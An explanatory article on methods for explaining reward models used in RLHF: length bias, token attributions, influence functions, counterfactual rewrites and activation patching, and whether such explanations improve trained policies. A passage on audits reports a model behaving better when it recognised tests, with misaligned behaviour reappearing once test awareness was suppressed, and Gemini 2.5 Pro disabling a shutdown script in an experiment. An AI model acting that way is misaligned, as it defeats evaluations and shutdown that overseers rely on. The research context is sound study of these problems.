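# Testing explanations of reward models by whether they improve trained language models

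## What is a reward model, and what does an explanation of one say?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer that response. Developers use these numbers to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy".

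A reward model's score comes with no reasons. Researchers have therefore built methods for explaining what the score depends on, and they often present these methods as a way to train better language models. This claim can be tested by acting on an explanation, training a policy, and comparing its answers with those of a policy trained without the explanation.

Learned reward models are one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, developers can often check an answer against a known solution, and for open-ended tasks some now use rubrics, explicit lists of criteria that a language model marks one by one. A learned reward model requires comparisons between answers instead of a known solution or a written list.

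### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$ form a preference pair. To make a reward model, developers typically replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*. They then train the resulting model on thousands of preference pairs.

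The usual training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ depend only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

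Take an invented case. The prompt is "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:35. How long is the journey?" One response reads "1 hour 25 minutes", which is right. The other restates the question, promises to work through it carefully, sets out the subtraction over five sentences and arrives at 1 hour 35 minutes. The labeller chose the short one. Suppose the reward model gives the short answer 1.0 and the long one 2.0. The gap is −1, the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Had the scores been the other way round, the probability would have been 0.73 and the loss 0.31. (To say that a reward model "prefers" the long answer means only that the long answer gets the higher score.)

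The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that it is unclear what a score means outside a comparison. Asking why an answer scored 2.0 is therefore slightly ill-posed, and it is better to ask why it scored higher than another answer.

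A reward model could come to score the wrong answer higher by learning to favor longer responses. In the reward-model training set that *RRM* (2024) examines, around 60% of the chosen responses are the longer of the two. A model that could see only which response was longer would have an average loss of 0.693 if it had no preference. Adding about 0.41 to the longer response's score would reduce the loss to 0.673 at best. That reduction is small, but gradient descent still favors it, and length is much easier to detect than an error in subtraction.

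Real reward models have faults of this sort, some favouring longer answers and others shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but picked the correct answer at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer models could score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and seem to have overcorrected. The experiment did not compare a padded wrong answer with a short right one, so the train example extrapolates slightly from the DeBERTa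 result.

### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. No weights change, and the reward model's faults directly affect which response is kept. Suppose the policy writes the long wrong answer one time in ten and the short right one otherwise. With a single sample, it is wrong 10% of the time. With sixteen samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one is the long wrong answer, and best-of-n selects that answer whenever it appears.

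Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser (often Proximal Policy Optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Over many rounds, the policy in the example would drift towards long workings, whether or not the final time was right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in preference data.

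### What a reward-model benchmark measures

Training policies is expensive, so researchers mostly test the reward model directly. Lambert and colleagues collected prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response and a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, and guessing gets 50%. The four main sections are Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The top open model in their ranking, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, reached 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard, which consists largely of trick questions and subtly altered instructions.

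*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*.

Accuracy doesn't reflect margins, so a win by 0.01 counts the same as a win by 10. It also doesn't show why a reward model got a pair wrong. The train question would count as one lost pair, and a reward model that lost fifty pairs because it favored padding would have the same accuracy as one that lost fifty for fifty unrelated reasons, even though the two would need quite different repairs.

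### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation describes a particular reward model and may not hold for another. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token (a word or word fragment that a language model reads and writes) in their vocabularies as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

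**Which tokens raised the score?** In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) define a token's attribution as how much the reward falls when a null token (in practice the padding token) replaces it and the rest of the response stays the same. Computing this exactly for a response of N tokens takes N extra runs of the reward model, so they estimate all N values together from the gradient, in one forward and one backward pass. Their reward model scores each step of reasoning separately, but the definition fits any differentiable reward model. *RED* (2024) instead takes the score of the response up to and including a token and subtracts the score just before it. These differences add up exactly to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt, which null-token attributions need not do. However, this method relies on scores for unfinished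 responses.

In the train example, suppose that blanking out "let us work through this carefully" lowers the long answer's score by 0.8, while blanking out the wrong "35" leaves it unchanged. Wu and colleagues propose using the attributions as token-level rewards in reinforcement learning, so that credit goes to the tokens that produced the score. Here the padding would get the credit, because a token attribution divides up the reward model's score without showing whether that score was right. The attribution can help diagnose this fault, but somebody has to look at the highlighted phrase and recognise it as padding.

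**Which training pairs taught the preference?** Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model's loss on a small validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. To detect length bias, they fill the validation set with pairs whose chosen response is both helpful and short, then rank training pairs by how much they raise the loss on that set. The highest-ranked pairs are suspected of teaching the bias. For the train question, these should be pairs in which a labeller chose a long, poor answer over a short, good one, and the natural action is to drop or relabel them. But the ranking depends on the validation set, and someone must already suspect length bias to build a set of concise answers. Min and colleagues had to build a different set to look for flattery.

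**Which internal features contribute to the score?** The last layer of a standard reward model is linear, and Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a toolkit on that fact. The score is $r = w_r^{\top} h + b_r$, where $h$ is the network's final internal activation, $w_r$ is a fixed vector of weights and $b_r$ is a constant. Splitting $h$ into parts therefore splits the score into parts. A sparse autoencoder can do this. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which people can name. Feature $i$, with strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, then contributes $f_i (w_r^{\top} d_i)$ to the score. If a feature for spelled-out working has strength 3.0 in the long train answer and 0 in the short one, and its direction has a weight of 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the long answer's score, which is more than the whole gap between the two answers'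 scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this decomposition into the reward model itself.

One possible action is to weaken the feature inside the model. Another is to change the training data. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses in safety data, kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as clearly about safety, and used them to rank preference pairs for removal.

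A component's contribution was a poor guide to its causal effect in the two reward models Nadaf tested. Nadaf ranked network components by their contributions and by what happened when their activations were swapped between the preferred and the dispreferred response. The mean rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The split into contributions is exact for components, but the network that produces $h$ is not linear, and other pathways may compensate when one of them changes. Nadaf's comparison covers attention and feed-forward layers but not sparse features, and it would be rash to assume that contribution is a better guide for those.

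Some explanations name a trait that affects the reward model's score, in ordinary language, such as "longer", "flatters the user" or "uses bullet points". To test one, researchers rewrite a response so that the trait changes and as little else as possible does. Jiang and colleagues have a language model worsen the preferred response, or improve the other one, along one of fifteen attributes, and record whether the preference flips. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) amplified five traits in this way and had both people and models compare the versions. The models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of cases and the padded one in 60.1%. A trait that changes the score a great deal is not necessarily a fault, because people may like it too. Reward models' preferences differed from people's least often for lists (roughly 15% of the time), which people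 also liked, and most often for jargon and vagueness (over half the time).

We can describe labellers' choices in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that a simple regression on 23 features of response pairs predicted human preferences with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. All else equal, labellers favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs.

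Fixed lists of traits miss any trait that nobody thought to list. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe the trait in its own words, and they check each candidate twice. In the train example, the candidate might be "sets out the working at length". Adding such working to "1 hour 25 minutes" should raise its score, and removing it from the wrong answer should lower that answer's score. At best, 48% of the trained explainer's candidates passed both checks, against 36% for GPT-4o on the same reward model. More than half of the trained explainer's candidates therefore failed at least one check, even though they were fluent and plausible. To act on an explanation, developers can insert the trait into rejected responses and fine-tune the reward model to keep scoring them below the chosen ones.

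### From an explanation to a better policy

The actions differ, but the route from any of them to a better language model has the same links:

explanation → intervention → changed reward model or reward signal → changed policy → better answers

An intervention is any action someone takes based on the explanation. Dropping pairs, adding pairs and editing features change the reward model. Token-level rewards change the signal that reaches the policy without changing the reward model.

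Any link can fail even when the ones before it hold. Suppose the explanation of the train example is correct, and padding did raise the wrong answer's score. A developer balances the training data for length, and the new reward model no longer rewards padding. But it may score responses to other prompts less accurately than the old one did. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment of this kind, in which length balancing weakened the association between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response. Alternatively, the reward model may improve on every test pair while the policy hardly changes, because the policy seldom wrote padded answers to begin with.

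Published studies stop at different steps of this process. Shi and colleagues retrained reward models on the altered data and scored them on RewardBench, so they tested the changed reward models but not policies trained with them. Wu and colleagues completed the process by training policies and marking their answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. The marking must be independent of the reward model used in training, because a policy trained on a faulty reward model will still score highly on it. For the question about train journeys, the final measurement is the share of journey times that the policy gets right.

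## Why judge an explanation by what it improves?

An explanation of a reward model is useful if acting on it leads to a better policy. Testing this by training a policy and counting correct journey times is slow and expensive. It is quicker to test whether people find the explanation convincing, or whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what changes the reward model's score. But people can be convinced by an explanation that isn't faithful, and even a faithful explanation may not help improve the policy.

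Suppose a developer is told that the long train answer scored higher because the reward model rewards careful working. This explanation is convincing because teachers reward careful working too. The developer could check it by replacing the five sentences of working with five sentences of chat about trains. If the score stays at 2.0, the working made no difference and the explanation was wrong. The faithful explanation might then be "Longer answers score higher", but this is useful only if the developer can act on it and the policy trained afterwards gets more journey times right.

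Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. In the train example, a developer who believed in the careful working would see nothing to fix. A safer standard is faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as how well an explanation fits a model. For reward models, researchers can test the fit by changing the response or the network's internal activations and checking whether the score moves as the explanation predicts.

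### Changing the response

To keep each rewrite close to the original response, Jiang and colleagues have GPT-4o first pick out the words that bear on an attribute, such as harmlessness, and then rewrite the response around those words. They call a rewrite a "counterfactual" if it flips the reward model's preference and a "semifactual" if it leaves the preference unchanged. They measure the reward model's sensitivity to an attribute as the share of comparisons in which the rewrite for that attribute flips the preference.

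They applied this to three small reward models, of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Only one had trained on a harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, that model's preferences were most sensitive to harmlessness and a few related attributes, and it behaved differently from the other two. This is encouraging because the training data gave an independent reason to expect that pattern.

Each flip is real, because the reward model did score the rewritten text. But the named attribute may not have caused the flip, since a rewrite meant to make an answer less helpful may also make it shorter or ruder. Jiang and colleagues' method found flips for both responses in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets of short replies, and in 33% on a dataset of longer ones. They also graded it on how close the rewrites stayed to the originals and how varied they were. None of these measures would detect a rewrite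 that changed two things at once.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this problem directly. They want the average treatment effect of an attribute on the reward $R$:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. Nobody has such pairs. A language model can write approximate ones, but GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when told to change only the attribute, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measures the effect of the typos.

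To fix this, they rewrite the answer twice, first removing the attribute and then restoring it, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have lost the original's typos, so typos don't affect the comparison. In the train example, a language model asked to shorten the wrong answer might also correct "1 hour 35 minutes" to "1 hour 25 minutes". Comparing the original with this rewrite would mix the effect of length with the effect of correctness. Lengthening the short version again gives a long, correct answer, so the two rewrites differ mostly in length.

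To test the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change its score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and −5.6 when rewritten back. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as typos became more frequent, as did the naive estimate, which compares average scores with and without the attribute. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

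The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. Length could well violate the first assumption. If the rewriter adds pleasantries whenever it lengthens an answer and cuts them whenever it shortens one, the estimate for length will include the effect of pleasantries, and rewriting twice won't remove it.

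The correction matters in practice. Developers designed one reward model to remove several of an earlier model's biases, including a bias towards length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than the naive comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from naive measurement. If so, developers who balance their data for length are sometimes correcting a much smaller bias than they think.

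Rewriting in both directions also underlies the check that He and colleagues apply to their trained explainer's candidates.

### Changing the network's activations

An explanation in terms of internal components needs a different test, and Nadaf compares one with the attributions it is supposed to check. A transformer computes its final activation by addition. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), and each block adds a vector to a running total that starts from the embedded text. The score divides among the blocks just as it does among sparse features, with $w_r$ again the weight vector of the last layer, or reward head:

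$$r = w_r^{\top} h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( w_r^{\top}\,\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^{\top}\,\text{mlp}^{(\ell)} \right) + b_r$$

(Nadaf treats a final normalisation step as part of $w_r$, so the split is exact only up to that simplification.)

Nadaf studied two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. For both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs in each of the three categories reported. A developer who used only contributions to look for the source of a bad preference would start at the end of the network.

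In the causal check, called activation patching, Nadaf replaces a block's activations on the preferred response with those from the dispreferred one. Patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair, while computing the contributions takes ten seconds. Nadaf patched only the first pair in each of three categories, so the two mean correlations mentioned earlier come from three pairs per model, not the full 695. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods rank the blocks in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean no relation.

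| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the most (5.60), but patching the late blocks with the largest contributions had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's feed-forward block had by far the largest effect (30.31).

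Nadaf's explanation, that other pathways compensate, can't account for the result at the last feed-forward block. Only the normalisation step and the reward head come after that block, so nothing is left to compensate. The cause may instead be a mismatch in token positions. Nadaf reads the contributions at the final token, but the patch copies activations position by position, only over the length the two texts share. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the preferred response's final token keeps its own activation, and patching the last block cannot change the score.

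The same procedure probably exaggerates the importance of the early layers. Replacing the first layer's output along most of the response changes what every later layer receives, so the effect will be large even if that layer has little to do with preferences. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The patched network may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Nadaf's library includes a check for such states, but this comparison uses plain patching. ArmoRM's score combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, but Nadaf uses their simple average as $w_r$, so the contributions do not add up to the model's actual score.

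A causal test can also be too easy to pass. Nadaf extracts directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity, adds them to Skywork's activations, and finds that the reward rises linearly. By default, the library adds the direction at the final layer, so it passes almost directly into the reward head. The slope should then be roughly the length of the head's weight vector $w_r$ times the cosine between $w_r$ and the concept direction. For all six concepts, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0. The linear rise therefore follows from how the reward is calculated, and is little evidence of whether the reward model uses these concepts when it scores a response.

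Nadaf's comparison discredits a common shortcut, which is to assume that changing a block will have a large effect because its contribution is large, without patching it to check. But the comparison covers only three pairs and has a mismatch in token positions, so it does not show that contributions mislead in general. The result does not apply to influence functions or rewriting tests, which do not use this decomposition. Nadaf also did not retrain any models, so the result leaves open whether acting on contributions would help train a better one.

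### The argument for testing improvement

Jiang, Reber, Nadaf and their respective colleagues all leave the effect on training to future work. The argument for testing that effect is that many developers of explanation methods promise better models, so the relevant evidence is whether models get better. This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to methods whose developers make that promise. Reber and colleagues present their method as a measuring instrument and say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to the language model trained on it.

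Standards that are easier to test, such as faithfulness, can't replace a test of usefulness, because some true explanations suggest no action. For example, Nadaf finds that the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses reaches half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers, and earlier in ArmoRM. This may be accurate, but it doesn't help a developer decide which training pairs to keep.

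In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between interpretability and usefulness in 90 sparse autoencoders, which they trained on three ordinary language models rather than reward models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which new texts would activate it. To score usefulness, they steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it wrote. A judge model then rated whether the text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

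The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest effect on the model's next word, the association disappeared. The figure does not transfer to reward models, because steering differs from training and the interpretability score measures when a feature is active but not what it does. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a well-described feature is a good one to act on.

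This approach also assumes that improvement is harder to fake than the alternatives, because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what a good explanation is. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues this from experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation. The reconstruction error fell, but the team could not say what a lower error was good for. They learned more from predictions that could fail. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team gave the research lower priority after results such as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' finding that simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful prompts.

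They also warn that a practical task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on real deception. Similarly, tuning an explanation method until it removes one kind of padding from one dataset shows little about how well it handles other faults.

The weakest premise is the last one, that if training guided by an explanation gives a better policy than the same training without it, the explanation's content made the difference. A false explanation can also improve the policy. For example, a method might flag 500 preference pairs as the source of a bias towards length. The method is wrong about length, but 400 of the pairs happen to come from one careless labeller. The developer drops all 500, and the new policy gets more journey times right.

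The improvement is real, which is enough for a developer who cares only about this policy. But the method may not work as well again, because the next dataset may have no careless labeller. Dropping 500 random pairs for comparison would rule out the possibility that a smaller dataset was enough to help, but it wouldn't expose the labeller. A faithfulness test might, because if the new reward model is just as sensitive to length as the old one, the gain came from somewhere else.

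A policy's failure to improve also doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, since any later step may have failed. An improvement test is therefore the right test of whether a method helps with training, but it needs to be paired with a faithfulness test to show why the method helped and whether it is likely to help again.

### Explanations with another purpose

Many researchers want explanations for reasons other than raising a score. An auditor wants to know what a model will do, and an audit can succeed by revealing that the model behaves badly. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. As the DeepMind team recount, when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic subtracted an internal direction associated with that recognition, misaligned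 behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The intervention made the model worse by the usual standard of improvement, but it helped the audit by showing that the 0% was misleading.

The DeepMind team see this as a point in favour of practical tests, provided the test fits the purpose. They define a "proxy task" broadly enough to include tests of understanding. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it, without having to improve the model. The test was imperfect because the second group had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and finding those was close to a text search.

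An explanation can also be tested by a prediction it leads to. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem, and the model always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first.

Others think any such task narrows the research too much. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to the incentives. It argues that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that lack their overhead, so the work that survives is whatever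 beat the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding.

The DeepMind team concede that undirected research may lead to the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they reply that researchers already find such work attractive and need little encouragement. Lindsey takes a middle position, using objective tasks to validate a finding at the end but not to steer the research before then.

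The case for understanding reward models is strongest when two models agree for different reasons. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, someone asks about a phone number, and two reward models with the same architecture both score a response that withholds private information above one that looks up the number's owner. When the better response is rewritten, the first model's preference flips if the response becomes less assertive or less appropriate in tone, among other changes, while the second model's flips only if the response becomes less sensitive or less informative. A benchmark would count both models as correct. Someone choosing which to trust with other people's personal details would want to know the difference, even if policies trained on them scored the same on every available test.

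## Can an explanation find preference data that should be removed or relabelled?

The most direct use of an explanation is to find the preference pairs that caused a reward model to learn a bad preference, so a developer can remove them or swap their labels. Most studies only find such pairs or retrain the reward model, without testing whether a language model trained with it improves.

### The influence of a single pair

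Retraining the reward model without each preference pair in turn would show how much that pair helps or harms the model's performance on a trusted validation set. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining.

Let $\theta$ be the reward model's parameters and $\ell_i$ the loss on pair $i$. Training on $n$ pairs looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. If pair $i$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the gradient is again zero:

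$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_j(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. The sum gives the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss) times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term gives the gradient of pair $i$. So

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$$

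By the chain rule, the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ then changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

This is the influence of pair $i$. The pair's gradient gives the direction in which the pair pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts that push for how quickly the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move, and the validation gradient shows whether the resulting movement raises the validation loss.

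A pair with positive influence is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, while a pair with negative influence helps. Removing a pair means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which changes the validation loss by about $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$.

Swapping the label has a larger effect than removing the pair. Let $m$ be the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and $p = \sigma(m)$ the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label. The pair's gradient is $-(1-p)\nabla m$ with the recorded label and $p\,\nabla m$ with the swapped one. These differ by $\nabla m$, so the predicted change from swapping is $-\mathcal{I}_i/(n(1-p))$. When the reward model is undecided ($p = 0.5$), a swap has twice the effect of a removal, which helps if the recorded label was wrong but doubles the harm if it was right.

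Suppose a reward model has only two parameters, a weight $a$ for being long and a weight $b$ for being correct, and trains on 20 pairs of answers about journey times. In ten pairs, the labeller chose between a long wrong answer and a short right one, and picked the long one six times. In the other ten, the labeller chose between a long right answer and a short wrong one, and picked the long one nine times. The best fit reproduces these rates exactly, with $a = 1.30$ and $b = 0.90$, so the reward model gives more weight to length than to correctness.

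The validation set is a single pair in which the short right answer beats the long wrong one. The reward model gives that outcome a probability of 0.4, so the loss is 0.916. The remaining quantities are

$$\nabla L_{\text{val}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.165 & -0.075 \\ -0.075 & 0.165 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 7.64 & 3.47 \\ 3.47 & 7.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

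Each of the six bad pairs has the gradient $(-0.4,\ 0.4)$. Extra weight on one of them moves the parameters at the rate $(1.67,\ -1.67)$, towards length and away from correctness, so its influence is $0.6 \times 1.67 + 0.6 \times 1.67 = 2.0$. The four pairs in which the labeller chose the short right answer each have an influence of −3.0. The other ten each have an influence of zero, because they move both parameters by the same amount, which leaves the gap on the validation pair unchanged.

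The example is small enough to retrain exactly and compare:

| Change to the bad pairs | Predicted change in validation loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one | −0.100 | −0.105 |
| Swap one label | −0.250 | −0.223 |
| Drop three | −0.300 | −0.357 |

The estimate is good for one dropped pair and gets worse as the change grows. Real experiments change hundreds of labels at once.

### Computing it for a large model

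Min and colleagues applied this to a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, but that still left 42 million parameters and a Hessian with nearly two quadrillion entries. No one can invert such a matrix, so they used DataInf, an approximation that Kwon and colleagues published in 2024:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( I - \frac{v_j v_j^{\top}}{\lambda + v_j^{\top} v_j} \right), \qquad v_j = \nabla \ell_j$$

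DataInf approximates the Hessian by the average of the matrices $v_j v_j^{\top}$, plus a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal. It then averages the inverses of the matrices $v_j v_j^{\top} + \lambda I$ instead of inverting their average, because each inverse has the simple form in the brackets. Computing an influence then requires only dot products between gradients.

In the two-parameter example with $\lambda = 0.1$, DataInf gives 2.86 for a bad pair instead of 2.0, and −4.29 for a good one instead of −3.0. Both values are 43% too large in magnitude, but their signs and order are right, and a developer who wants a ranking needs only the order. The order could change far more easily in a network with 42 million parameters. Min and colleagues could not check this because exact influences are infeasible to compute at that scale, so they judge the method by how well it finds biased pairs.

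Storage is the other obstacle, because each gradient takes 160 MB. To shrink a gradient, Min and colleagues shuffle its entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, and sum them in 65,536 equal bins. This roughly preserves dot products and reduces the gradient to 256 KB. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients takes 11.1 hours and computing the influences another minute and a half, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. The compression did not make detection worse.

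### Finding swapped labels

Min and colleagues tested detection by planting faults, so they knew which pairs a good detector should flag. They used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of people's choices between two assistant replies. To plant length bias, they took 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the chosen one wherever it wasn't already, which swapped 6.56% of all labels. To plant sycophancy, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how much each response flattered or agreed with the user, then swapped the labels in pairs where the chosen response was slightly less sycophantic than the other. This swapped 4.17% of all labels.

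The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures detection. It is the probability that a randomly drawn swapped pair ranks above a randomly drawn untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of four other ranking methods, based on the reward model's own confidence in each label, reached 0.616 for length and 0.585 for sycophancy.

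An AUC of 0.8 still means a lot of false alarms. To catch 80% of the labels swapped for length, a developer would also have to flag 34% of the untouched pairs. That comes to about 5,500 flagged pairs, of which one in seven has a swapped label. For sycophancy it is about one in sixteen. (Some of the untouched pairs may have been mislabelled from the start, so the true rates are probably better.)

Min and colleagues did not compare their length result with a simple baseline that checks only whether the chosen response is longer. Every label they swapped for length favours the longer response, so this check would catch all the swapped pairs. Given the length proportions in the data, its AUC would be between 0.64 and 0.70. Counting tokens would therefore probably beat all four of the other ranking methods, and it would account for a good part of the influence functions' lead. When Min and colleagues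 used a validation set of pairs whose chosen response was longer, the AUC fell to 0.202, almost as far below 0.5 as it had been above, as one would expect from a ranking that mostly follows length.

They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response in each pair was more helpful, and flagged pairs where the model disagreed with the label. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions caught 5.3% more of the length swaps than GPT-4o and 14.8% more of the sycophancy swaps. The sycophancy result is more impressive, because no simple count can detect flattery. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well match influence functions.

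The method needs few trusted pairs, but they have to resemble the training data. Nearly the full AUC was reached with fifty validation pairs for length and about a hundred for sycophancy. When Min and colleagues took the validation pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as using the reward model's confidence, which requires no validation set.

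### Finding labels that were wrong to begin with

The most convincing evidence comes from the original, unaltered Anthropic-HH labels. Min and colleagues selected the 100 pairs with the highest influence and 100 random pairs. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged them without seeing the original labels.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
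| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

A length counter alone probably wouldn't do this, because the judges were looking for the more helpful response, not the shorter one. In several of the flagged pairs, the response the original labeller chose contained false information.

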